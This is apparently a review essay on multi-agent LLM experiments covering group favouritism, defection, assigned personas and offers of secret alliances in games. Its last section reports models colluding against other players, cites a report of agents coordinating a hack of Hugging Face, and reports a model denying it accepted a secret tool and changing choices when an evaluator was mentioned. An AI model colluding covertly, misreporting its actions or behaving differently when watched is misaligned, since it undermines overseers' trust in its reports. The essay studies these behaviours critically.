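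When an individual's record conflicted with the group's, 11 of the OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider, while the four smallest still preferred the stingy insider. Showing the labels moved some mid-sized models back towards the group. For example, gpt-4.1 went from −1.6 to about +0.5.

Chen calls all of this conformity to what agents have seen their group do. But each agent's log lists only the divisions it took part in, so it mostly shows how other members treated that agent. If members of its own group gave it more than outsiders did, the agent may favour them in return. Agents also favour newcomers who have given them nothing, so direct repayment can't be the whole explanation, but they may be repaying anyone who has the same label as those who gave to them.

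Agents also seem to repeat their own past behaviour. When the log contained only the agent's own past favouritism, gpt-4.1 still favoured its group by 5.36 points, compared with 6.42 after the full polarized script. The flagship gpt-6-astra, by contrast, split the points evenly almost every time in live games, which gave it an even-handed history to follow. It favoured its group by 5.0 points when it saw only others' divisions and by 0.2 when it saw only its own.

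Claude Opus 5.5 is the exception to Chen's account. It favoured the other group by 3.23 points after seeing its own group do so, but hardly favoured its own group after the polarized script. An agent that only copied what it saw would have followed both scripts. Opus 5.5 also repaid a generous outsider. These results give no evidence of a built-in preference for one's own group, so they don't contradict Chen's conclusion on that point. But, as Chen acknowledges, the model seems to have a built-in reluctance to favour its own side, so observed behaviour can't be the whole explanation. The experiment doesn't show where the reluctance comes from.

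### Leaving a group and joining another

Chen also tested whether agents stay with a group that turns on them. Five scripted rounds followed ten real ones, and in them two members of the agent's own group targeted it while the others went along. In 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agent then gave much less even to members who had not been involved. Agents mostly kept their points rather than giving them to the other group. When they later divided points between one of the two attackers and an uninvolved outsider, agents in 14 models gave the attacker almost nothing.

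In a version with three groups, agents could give up three of their ten points to leave their group. In 13 of the models, no agents left when nothing bad had happened. In 14 models, 92% to 100% left after their own group betrayed them. When another group had attacked theirs, all agents left in gpt-4.1, gpt-4o and gpt-6-astra, and 30% to 72% left in several other models. Some of these models had produced statements that they would never leave. Most of the agents that left joined the neutral third group instead of the attackers.

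Chen interprets the gap between words and actions as hidden disloyalty. It could also be prudence, since an agent that has just lost points to repeated attacks may expect more of them, and it loses only three points by getting away.

Wealth alone attracted few agents. When three groups had unequal wealth and everyone could move for free, nobody moved in eight models and at most 10% did in six others. When the richest other group invited agents to join, all of them accepted in gpt-4o-mini and 93% did in gpt-4o, but no more than 3% did in GPT-5.2, gpt-5.4, gpt-5.6-terra, o3 and two other models. The Claude models almost never accepted. Agents could already move for free, so the invitation added little except a sign of welcome. Chen thinks agents respond to being wanted, but a weaker model might also take an invitation as a suggestion about what to do.

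When their group label changed, 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured strangers from the new group over strangers from the old one, by as much as 9.8 points in gpt-5.6-terra. However, gpt-5.6-terra, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 still mostly described themselves as members of the old group. Some models kept rewarding old partners who had treated them well, while others stopped doing so.

A group could also win back a member it had betrayed. Fifteen neutral rounds after one of four endings to the episode, gpt-5.6-terra favoured its group as follows:

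| What happened after the betrayal | Favouritism towards the in-group |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The attackers apologised | 6.1 |
| The attackers returned the points | 6.9 |
| The rest of the group publicly reprimanded the attackers | 9.3 |

This fits Chen's idea that agents take their cue from the group's behaviour. Chen also predicted that agents would become more generous to the whole group after one member won a prize and shared it, but they changed only how they treated the winner. Chen attributes this to agents learning norms from repeated behaviour rather than a single act. That explanation is plausible, but Chen proposed it after seeing the result.

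### How far the wording matters

Chen repeated the main comparison with four wordings of the prompt. In the free version, the cue effect varied by 3 to 5 points. Replacing "group" with "team" alone raised it to the maximum in gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.6-terra. With a stake, the cue effect stayed small under every wording, but the history effect varied by more than 2 points in 8 of the 15 OpenAI models. A plain-prose version of the prompt removed most or all of the history effect in some smaller and mid-sized models. The effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10 in gpt-4.1-mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 in gpt-4o.

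The model that best illustrates the history effect stops showing it when the prompt is written in ordinary prose. Ye and colleagues found that models were similarly sensitive to prompt layout in the prisoner's dilemma. In nine stronger models, however, the history effect stayed above 2 points under every wording, and Chen makes the strong claim only for those nine.

The paper is a single-author preprint with only four to eight societies in each condition, which is enough to detect differences as large as those between the scripts but not to rank similar models reliably. Fifteen of the 18 models come from OpenAI, and the Claude models took only six of the tests.

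### Voting along the label

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing alliance formation than experiments on dividing points do. It placed 9 to 25 agents from three to five families of open models in two voting games. In one, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In the other, they had to vote one another out until only a few remained. Each round, every agent cast a vote and sent it, with a short message, to two others of its choice. All the agents had the same goal, and none gained or lost by being elected or removed.

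The experimenters either hid the model families, showed them, or shuffled the names so that every agent had a false one. They then linked agents whose votes followed each other's messages, looked for clusters, and scored how well the clusters matched the labels, from about 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The ranges below cover different group sizes and compositions, with 50 games for each.

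| What agents saw | Leader election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No family names | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

Factions also formed around colours, so family names were not essential. With shuffled names, factions formed around the displayed labels even though these were false. Similar models therefore did not group together merely because their reasoning or writing was alike.

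Labels made it harder for these agents to agree on one candidate, though they could in principle have helped. Across strictly cooperative tasks, groups with labels took 30% more rounds on average, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The blocs resemble coalitions because some agents coordinated more closely with one another than with the rest, but they gained nothing by it. No agent lost anything individually by voting with its label, so a stake like Chen's might weaken the factions. As in Lee's simulation, the games ran for many rounds, so it is hard to separate the direct effect of the labels from the effect of earlier exchanges.

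Agents may also be more easily persuaded by others with the same label. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 open models questions with one correct answer, after showing them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. When everyone had a colour, they adopted it 16.4% of the time if it came from participants of their own colour and 4.2% of the time if it came from the other colour. Adding a participant from the other group who gave the correct answer raised agreement with a wrong in-group majority from 16.7% to 21.4%, averaged over three kinds of group.

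Asking the models to reason before answering halved the rate without labels to 6.7% and removed most of the group effects. With colours, a small difference remained between the agent's own group (8.0%) and the other (4.8%).

### Humans and copies of the same model

A label can also identify the other players as humans or AIs. In a second version of their experiment, Wang and colleagues told agents that the other group consisted entirely of humans, and the favouritism disappeared. Soffer and colleagues found a similar pattern when a majority gave wrong answers. Models followed a majority labelled as AI assistants more often than an unlabelled one (17.4% against 13.3%), but did not follow a majority labelled as humans significantly less often (11.8%).

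Wang and colleagues argue that models have an underlying bias against out-groups, which a learned norm about humans suppresses. Their results are consistent with this, but would look the same if models simply treated "human" as information about the recipient. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may reward deference to people, or that models may treat unlabelled participants as human by default. In the second case, a human label would change little because it adds no information.

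Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models that they were playing against themselves. In their public goods game, two players received ten points in each of 20 rounds, and every point put into the common pot returned 0.8 points to each player. The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or by the model's own name. The name was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3.

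In the original version, the name increased cooperation when both players were told to maximise their own points, but reduced it when both were told to put collective welfare first. A selfish player may have good reason to cooperate with a copy, since a copy will probably make the same choice, and some models did mention that both players had similar reasoning abilities. But that similarity gives a player with collective aims no reason to contribute less.

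The effect largely vanished in a reworded version, which also dropped the reminders of the opponent's name and the request for reasoning. These are the changes in the average contribution when both players had selfish instructions:

| Model | Original version | Reworded version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

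In Long and Teplica's results, the average size of the change fell from 1.8 points to 0.4 across all 36 combinations of model and instructions, and its direction reversed in 14 of them. They consider the effect slightly weaker but preserved, which seems inconsistent with these results.

They also ran games in which four copies of a model actually played one another. With collective instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 now contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when it was told that the others were copies, while GPT-4o showed no significant change under any instructions. All four players had the same name in these games, so the copies had no outsider to side against.

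## Assigned personas

The personas that researchers assign to agents are of three kinds:

- A *social role*, such as industrialist or activist, comes with interests. It usually changes what the agent is trying to achieve.
- A *personality trait*, such as agreeableness, should in principle change only the agent's manner. A rude negotiator may want the same price as a polite one.
- An *instructed attitude*, such as "aggressive", tells the agent how to play. It changes the strategy directly, even if the goal stays the same.

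Actual prompts blur these differences, as the personalities used by Mori and Johnson did. For instance, a description of a disagreeable person may include the word "selfish", which concerns goals as much as manner.

### Four roles in a climate game

Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, test whether assigned social roles outweigh payoffs. In their four-player game, an industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, a government regulates or doesn't, an activist campaigns or doesn't, and a citizen buys cheap goods or green ones. Each agent chose once, without talking to the others or seeing their choices. The game therefore measures whether separate choices fit together, not whether agents can negotiate an alliance. Also, when all four choose the green option, no player is left outside the group.

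The 53 scenarios each combine a story with payoffs for all 16 possible outcomes. In 41 of them, everyone going green is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player could earn more by changing only its own choice. In the other 12, the equilibrium is that no one goes green. In one of these, about a debt crisis, the industrialist earns at least 9.5 points by polluting and at most 3 by producing cleanly.

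Manoranjan and Gaikwad varied two things: whether agents received a description of their role, and whether they saw the payoffs or only the story. They ran four open models five times on every scenario in all four conditions. In the green scenarios, the agents reached an equilibrium in these shares of 205 games:

| Model | Personas, payoffs hidden | No personas, payoffs hidden | Personas, payoffs visible | No personas, payoffs visible |
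|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.3% | 96.1% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 95.6% | 97.6% | 52.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 98.0% | 90.2% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.5% | 93.2% |

In the 12 polluting scenarios, with 60 games per condition, Llama and Mistral never reached an equilibrium. When payoffs were visible and no personas were assigned, Qwen-32B reached one in 90.0% of games and Qwen-7B in 65.0%. Qwen-32B reached none in the other conditions. Qwen-7B reached one in 6.7% of games with hidden payoffs, both with and without personas, and in no games with personas and visible payoffs.

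Without personas, showing the payoffs lowered Qwen-32B's rate in the green scenarios from 96.1% to 16.6%. Manoranjan and Gaikwad highlight this fall and attribute it to removing personas as well as showing payoffs, but neither condition had personas. Removing personas raised the rate from 89.3% to 96.1% when payoffs were hidden, but lowered it from 74.6% to 16.6% when they were visible.

The prompt for agents without personas described them as players in a strategic game and instructed them to choose the best response to the others' expected actions. This instruction replaced the role description, so the comparison is between two different instructions rather than between a persona and no instruction.

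Even so, Qwen-32B's poor performance in the green scenarios is odd. It had the payoffs and instructions to find a best response, which should have made the green equilibrium easier to find. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that the Qwen models follow payoffs once the persona is removed. The results would also fit a model that responds to the phrase "strategic game" by avoiding the green options, regardless of their payoffs. Such a model would do better in the polluting scenarios and worse in the green ones.

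### Do the roles override the payoffs?

Personas kept agents away from the polluting equilibrium, but a single agent can prevent that equilibrium. The activist is described as coordinating pressure for ambitious climate action. If it therefore campaigns when silence has the higher payoff, the players can't reach the polluting equilibrium, even if the other three follow their payoffs exactly. The equilibrium rates therefore don't show which players stayed in role.

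Agents with personas still responded to the payoffs. In the polluting scenarios with hidden payoffs, all four agents went green in 45.0% of Llama's games and 58.3% of Mistral's. When the payoffs were visible, this never happened with any of the four models. Showing the payoffs eliminated the all-green outcome but didn't produce the polluting equilibrium, so "overrides" is too strong a word for the roles' effect.

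The same figures cast doubt on the claim that Llama is nearly invariant. Its equilibrium rate hardly moved, staying between 93.2% and 100% in the green scenarios and at zero in the polluting ones, where it never reached the polluting equilibrium. But its behaviour in the polluting scenarios changed considerably. All four Llama agents went green in 45.0% of games with personas and hidden payoffs, in 26.7% without personas, and in none with visible payoffs.

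Which equilibrium the agents reached is also less certain than whether they reached one. Manoranjan and Gaikwad say that when Qwen-32B agents had no personas and could see the payoffs, 88.6% of their equilibria were the outcome in which nobody goes green. But their detailed counts record no such outcome in any condition. For one of their statistical tests, they treated every equilibrium in a polluting scenario as that outcome.

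They also changed the wording of the personas. The paper mentions seven versions, although its appendix describes only the original and five variants:

- a more detailed rewording of the same descriptions
- a bare role name, such as "You are the industrialist agent in this game"
- a stereotype, such as an executive who sees regulation as a threat
- the original description plus an order to put payoffs first and use the persona only for style
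- the original description with a new job title, such as "Business Leader"

Across the versions, a scenario produced 2.2 to 2.4 kinds of outcome on average, and sometimes as many as five. Manoranjan and Gaikwad take this as proof that the wording matters. They support it with a test showing that the four models varied to a similar degree, but such a test can't rule out chance variation within each model. To do that, they would have to repeat the same wording and count the different outcomes. The test does suggest that Llama varied about as much as the others, which again makes it hard to call Llama invariant.

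Manoranjan and Gaikwad don't report separate results for each version, which would have been more useful. The instruction to put payoffs first comes closest to separating a persona's effect on goals from its effect on manner, because agents keep the role but are told to choose by payoff. If agents reached the polluting equilibrium under this instruction, the original personas must have been working as goals.

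### Agreeable players

Most experiments on personality use the *Big Five* traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) first gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a standard 44-item personality questionnaire 20 times each. All three scored about 4.25 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with a human average of 3.66.

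The models then played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against five fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move. The prompt gave either the rules alone or the rules and the model's own questionnaire scores. All three models cooperated more when the prompt included their scores.

This result is strange if the questionnaire measures a tendency that already guides the model's play, because an accurate description of that tendency should change little. Telling the model that its agreeableness is 4.27 out of 5 probably worked as a request to act agreeably. The questionnaire may still measure something real about how the model answers questions, but that need not determine its moves in a game.

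The extra cooperation was not always wise, since cooperating with an opponent that always defects earns nothing, while defecting earns a point. GPT-3.5-turbo became more cooperative towards opponents that always defected or moved at random, but not significantly more so towards those that rewarded cooperation. Later models were more selective about which opponents they cooperated with.

Sakai and colleagues also set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and kept the other four at their measured values. Agreeableness had by far the greatest influence on cooperation. Hedrih (2026) reports in a press account, *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, that none of the models became clearly exploitative, even at these extreme settings. Sakai and colleagues therefore say that personality prompts bias behaviour rather than control it.

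More detailed characters also seem to have modest effects. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 Portuguese characters, including a trusting psychology student, a profit-minded car salesman and a man who retaliates when betrayed. Four small open models played these characters in a 15-round game with the same payoffs as Sakai's. Before each choice, the model exchanged a message with its partner, which was always GPT-4.1 mini with no character or set strategy.

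Both players chose to split in roughly 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most consistently, while the "analytical" ones exploited their partner most often. But the analytical group had only two characters, one who analyses everything coolly and one who loves risk. The 160 games also amount to only one per combination of character, model and temperature, so differences between groups of characters may partly reflect a few unusual games.

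The choice of model mattered at least as much. Phi4 and Ministral 3 were almost uniformly cooperative, although nine of the 20 characters had low agreeableness. The two Gemma models varied more. Some Ministral agents also told their partner their decision in advance, at the end of their message, which may have helped both sides cooperate.

### Disagreeable teams

Assigning agents a personality can change how they talk without changing what they achieve. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) gave every member of a team the same personality. The disagreeable version described the agent as very unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic.

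In teams of GPT-4o agents writing code, the share of communicative acts that were questions, objections or proposals, rather than acknowledgements of what another agent had said, rose from 44% to 93%. The number of project milestones these teams completed fell only from 10.9 to 9.5, which was not statistically significant. In teams developing research ideas, the number of milestones fell from 10.5 to 3.5. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that code has to meet formal requirements however badly the agents work together, whereas a research proposal depends on their discussion. This is plausible, but the coding samples were small. For Claude Sonnet 4, the estimated effect was close to zero, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a large loss or a large gain.

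In bargaining, personality had a drastic effect. A buyer and a seller exchanged offers over a product, and these are the shares of 100 negotiations that ended in agreement:

| Personality given to both sides | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 18% | 31% |
| Very agreeable | 71% | 26% | 60% |
| Very disagreeable | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct and sceptical, in neutral words | 16% | 7% | 10% |

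Keluskar and colleagues introduced the last version to find out how much of the effect came from hostile words such as "cold" and "harsh". It describes the agent as direct, candid, independent-minded and sceptical of consensus. The effect was much smaller with this version, and they conclude that hostile language exaggerates a real effect of the trait. But this version also leaves out "selfish" and "uncooperative", the words most relevant to whether an agent should accept an offer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of hostility from that of selfishness.

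They also argue that asking models to be more agreeable adds little because training has already made them so cooperative. The bargaining results contradict this, since agreement nearly doubled in both GPT-4o and Claude.

One pilot is more relevant to coalitions because it put a single disagreeable agent in a team whose other members had no assigned personality. GPT-4o's research teams completed 9.7 milestones when this agent came first in the order, 4.2 when it came second and 7.6 when it came third. Keluskar and colleagues counted milestones, which don't show whether the other members ignored the disagreeable agent or joined forces against it.

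### Following orders

A few adjectives can reduce agreement from 37% to 1%, but this doesn't show that a model has no tendency of its own. If a model follows an instruction to be selfish, that shows only that any contrary tendency is too weak to override the instruction.

Keluskar and colleagues tried to rule out simple obedience by adding control agents that were told to keep making offers but never accept one. With GPT-4o, disagreeable agents changed their opening offer in 90% of negotiations, close to the 95% for agents without a personality, while the control agents did so in 63%. With DeepSeek, disagreeable agents changed their opening offer less often than the control agents (47% against 87%). A disagreeable personality is therefore not equivalent to an order to refuse, but it could still be equivalent to another order, such as "be selfish and uncooperative", which is close to the wording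 of the prompt.

*Representation engineering* avoids the problem of written orders by changing the activity inside the network while the model runs, so the prompt need not mention personality. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) used it to make models more agreeable. The models became easier to exploit, and in games with communication they lied less, whatever their opponent did. The similarity to Sakai's results suggests that agreeableness can affect play without an explicit instruction to be agreeable, but it doesn't show how agreeable a model is when nobody intervenes.

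To learn about that, it helps to see what a model does when the instruction leaves the choice open. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, asked GPT-4o to write complete strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds, with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. It wrote 25 strategies for each attitude and turned them into computer programs, which then played one another. With the basic prompt, each kind of strategy earned these average points per round against the opponent named on the left:

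| Opponent | Aggressive strategy | Cooperative strategy | Neutral strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

Two players who always cooperate earn 3 points each, so the neutral strategies did almost exactly as well as the cooperative ones. Willis and colleagues infer that GPT-4o leans towards cooperation even when asked to be neutral, perhaps because of training meant to align it with human values.

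The inference is reasonable, but others are possible. Over 1,000 rounds, a purely selfish player also has good reason to cooperate with anyone who is likely to retaliate. Strategies of this kind are known for doing well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-4o's training data surely includes descriptions of them. A neutral strategy in a game where cooperation doesn't benefit the player would better test whether the model is inclined to cooperate for its own sake.

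The aggressive strategies also depended on how GPT-4o wrote them. When it had to criticise and rewrite its first draft, aggressive strategies became more cooperative and earned 2.20 points against one another instead of 1.81. Aggression was the best reply to an aggressive opponent with the basic prompt, but not with the rewritten strategies, because cooperative ones earned 2.53 points against aggressive opponents. The same happened when GPT-4o first devised a strategy for a story, such as a trade negotiation, and then adapted it to the game. Every prompt used the word "aggressive", so even a direct instruction about attitude leaves much to the model's interpretation.

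### Whom agents listen to

Obedience is a much weaker explanation when the persona belongs to another agent. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) paired an agent that had no persona with a partner described only by gender or race. The two started with opposing answers to a science question or opposing views on a debatable claim. The researchers had language models generate these opening answers in advance, kept them the same for every persona, and counted how often the agent without a persona switched to its partner's position.

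The partner's assigned persona affected how often it succeeded. For GPT-4o in the persuasion task, partners with a White persona succeeded in 66.4% of cases, at least 9.9 percentage points below any other racial persona. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, partners with a male persona succeeded in 40.8%, at least 3.8 points below any other gender. Across the three models and both tasks, the gap between the most and least persuasive personas averaged 6.7 points.

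No one had told the agent to trust some groups more than others, so these differences come from associations the model already had. Li and colleagues compare the lower trust in men and White people to public distrust of elites. The lower trust could also be a side effect of training models not to discriminate against disadvantaged groups, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

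When both agents had personas, each gave in more readily to a partner with the same persona. This also happened in larger groups and over several rounds. Similarly, Soffer and colleagues found that models more often adopted a wrong answer when it came from participants of their own colour. The persona works here as a group label, although it is meant to describe a single agent.

This result concerns persuasion rather than alliances, and the agents had no points to win or lose. But in a game decided by votes, agents that are more easily persuaded by others with similar personas could end up voting as a bloc without any of them proposing it. An experimenter who assigns personas to make a simulation more varied may therefore also be determining which agents end up in the same faction.

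## Offers of secret alliance and the operator's instructions

Few of the experiments so far asked an agent outright whether it would join one player against the others. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offer one of four players a secret advantage that it can share with one other player. If both agree, they form a coalition against the other two.

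### One player in four

The study uses two games. In *Liar's Bar*, a player lays one to three cards face down and claims they all match the round's target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim. A player who is caught bluffing or challenges wrongly pulls the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers, so the risk of elimination rises from one in six on the first pull to certainty on the sixth. A player can therefore bluff safely if the next player is an ally who never challenges.

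In *Cleanup*, players earn a point for each apple they collect. Apples stop growing if the nearby river gets too dirty, but cleaning it earns nothing. Players can also "zap" a neighbour, who then can't move or collect apples for five steps.

Zeng and Rudzicz offer two secret tools. A private channel lets the two allies exchange messages every turn. A strategic hint gives both of them advice, such as never to challenge each other. The offer has three steps:

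1. The agent accepts or refuses. Refusing carries no penalty.
2. If it accepts, it chooses one of the other three players as its partner.
3. The partner receives an invitation and also accepts or refuses. The tool works only if both agree, and the other two players never hear of it.

In the basic version of the offer, models are told that the tool comes from the game's designer and that it is secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models still accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the four smallest accepted all 4,000 of their offers. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time.

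An agent that accepts the offer may still end up without an ally. GPT-4.1 accepted every hint but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's hint offers led to an alliance. DeepSeek-R1 chose Claude almost as often and formed an alliance in 5% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose GPT-4.1, and 97% of its hint offers led to an alliance. A single model that refuses can therefore block most of the alliances in its group if the others prefer it as a partner.

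### What the allies did

Zeng and Rudzicz also let four small models play on after the offer, in three runs of each condition. These are the average scores per game before and after the private channel opened:

| Game | Allies | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar | 10.3 → 31.8 | 3.0 → 3.1 |
| Cleanup | 6.8 → 5.9 | 5.5 → 0.3 |

In Liar's Bar, the allies' challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%. They had agreed on this themselves, since 73.7% of their 1,869 messages contained a promise not to challenge. Some messages were confused, and in one a player called Luke agreed to take down both Lily and himself. The hint tells allies not to challenge each other, so the results with the channel are better evidence that the models can work out an alliance on their own.

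In Cleanup, the allies zapped no more often than before. They may have stopped zapping each other and concentrated on the outsiders.

Zeng and Rudzicz use a definition of collusion that requires the allies to gain and the outsiders to lose, and they find that both games meet it. For the private channel, however, Liar's Bar clearly shows only a gain for the allies, and Cleanup only a loss for the outsiders. The outsiders in Liar's Bar scored less than the same models did in runs without any tool (3.9 points), but they were already behind before the channel opened. The allies in Cleanup scored about the same as they did without the channel.

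Agents have also acted together outside games. A 2026 report by the evaluation group METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes how OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face.

### The same tool in other words

Zeng and Rudzicz wrote five more versions of the offer. The neutral one still describes private, exclusive access but doesn't mention unfairness, the designer, or fighting and eliminating other players. Another version removes only the designer, and a third removes only the word "unfair". The remaining two raise ethical concerns about using the tool, and one of them also warns of penalties such as disqualification.

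The table shows how often some of the models accepted the private channel and the hint, in that order.

| Model | Openly unfair | Neutral | With ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 62%, 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100%, 98% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 16% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0%, 0% | 58%, 90% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 49% | 0%, 0% |

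Both models that had refused the unfair offer accepted the neutral one about half the time or more. Raising ethical concerns lowered the acceptance rate to between 0% and 16% for all the larger models, but three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time.

Claude still refused when only the mention of the designer or only the word "unfair" was removed, so no single phrase accounts for its refusals. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the hint 86% of the time without the word "unfair", but still refused the channel.

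Concern for the outsiders does not easily explain some of the other changes. Qwen2.5-7B accepted the channel every time when the offer described it as unfair, but only 19% of the time without that description. Mixtral 8x7B never accepted the hint when the offer raised ethical concerns, but accepted it 52% of the time when the offer also threatened penalties.

The designer's apparent approval also affected some models. Without it, acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52% for GPT-4.1 and to zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Most models hardly reacted, as Zeng and Rudzicz rightly note, but these two may have accepted the channel partly to comply with whoever ran the game.

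Four newer models also responded to the wording:

| Model | Unfair channel | Unfair hint | Neutral channel | Neutral hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

These models refused unfair offers more often than most of the original twelve did, but how often they refused depended on the tool. Opus 5 always accepted the unfair channel and never accepted the unfair hint, while GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the hint more often than the channel.

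When the prompt mentioned an evaluator, Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral tools, including when the prompt said that the evaluator could not see its decision. It also denied having accepted a secret tool whenever the model's own report was the observer's only source of information. Asking agents whether they have formed an alliance therefore cannot replace checking the record.

### Fixed choices and gradual changes

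Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a model almost always makes the same choice when given the same prompt, and that intermediate rates appear when the wording varies. The 4,000 identical acceptances support this, as does a result for Opus 5. When the prompt said that an evaluator could see its decision, Opus 5 accepted the unfair channel in 10 of 50 trials (20%), with ten trials for each of five paraphrases. The published spread between the paraphrases is so large that all ten acceptances must have come from one of them.

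But GPT-5.6 Sol, which Zeng and Rudzicz cite as an example, doesn't fit this pattern. It accepted the unfair hint in 68% of trials, and its rates for the five paraphrases had a standard deviation of 14.8 points. If the model had a 68% chance of accepting in every trial, ten trials per paraphrase would produce the same standard deviation, √(0.68 × 0.32 / 10), or 14.8 points. These results therefore show no sign that the paraphrases made a difference. Qwen2.5-72B's 58% for the neutral channel also came from a single wording. Choices are fixed within many of these prompts, but not all.

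A gradual change in the average can also come from abrupt changes in individual conversations. In another test, GPT-4.1 received the offer ten times in one conversation, with stronger ethical objections each time. Across 20 such conversations, the acceptance rate fell steadily from 100% to 40% over the ten offers. Within each conversation, the model switched from accepting to refusing at most once, and the average fell gradually because these switches happened at different points.

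### What the neutral offer leaves out

The neutral offer changes neither the tool nor the payoffs, so it counts as a frame in the sense used here. The threat of disqualification doesn't, because it adds a possible penalty. But a description can also give an agent information about what counts as fair play. Private deals are part of Diplomacy, while showing a friend your cards in poker is cheating. All eight open models in the study reported no knowledge of Liar's Bar. A model without that knowledge may be unable to determine whether a secret alliance is legitimate or cheating, and the word "unfair" implies that it is cheating.

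On this view, a model could consistently refuse to cheat and still accept the neutral offer, because it has no reason to think that accepting one is cheating.

The neutral offer still gives enough facts for a careful reader to infer the harm. The tool is private, only some players can have it, and the game is competitive. Zeng and Rudzicz add that someone who wants agents to collude has no reason to label the tool unfair, so a model that needs the label is unsafe either way. I find this convincing about safety, but it doesn't settle whether the model lacked information or merely reacted to alarming words.

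An offer could help settle the question if it stated plainly that two players will not know about the tool and will probably score lower, without calling this unfair or talking about fighting them. A model that refused this offer but accepted the neutral one probably accepted the neutral one because it lacked this information. None of the six versions is worded this way. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed only the word "unfair", the remaining hostile language still conveyed harm.

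To check whether the neutral wording makes models accept anything, the researchers also offered fair tools, open to every player, in two styles. With an explicit assurance of fairness, Qwen2.5-72B always accepted them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. In neutral wording, Qwen refused both tools every time, while Claude refused one and accepted the other 37% of the time. These two models therefore accepted the secret tools more readily than the fair ones under this wording, which rules out indiscriminate compliance.

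This doesn't show that the models chose the secret tools because they recognised them as unfair. A tool available to everyone gives no player an advantage, so it is less useful in a competition. One of the fair tools also offered a review of "card distributions", which could sound like a look at other players' hands.

### Changing the objective

The agents in these tests also had an instruction to maximise their survival and points. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed this instruction but kept the rules and scoring, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the unfair hint fell from 100% to 14%, while its acceptance of the unfair channel stayed at 100%. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hint and 68% for the channel. Acceptance rates didn't change for the eight open models, Gemini or Claude.

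When GPT-4.1 explained its decisions without the instruction, it mentioned fairness in all 18 refusals. With the instruction, it acknowledged the unfairness in 90% of its acceptances, about as often as Claude did in its refusals (87.5%). This acknowledgement means little by itself, since the offer had used the word. But the comparison suggests that the instruction changed how much weight GPT-4.1 gave to fairness, at least when deciding about the hint. It is unclear why GPT-4.1 always accepted the channel. One possible reason is that a hint is useful only for winning, whereas a model may see a channel as just a way to talk.

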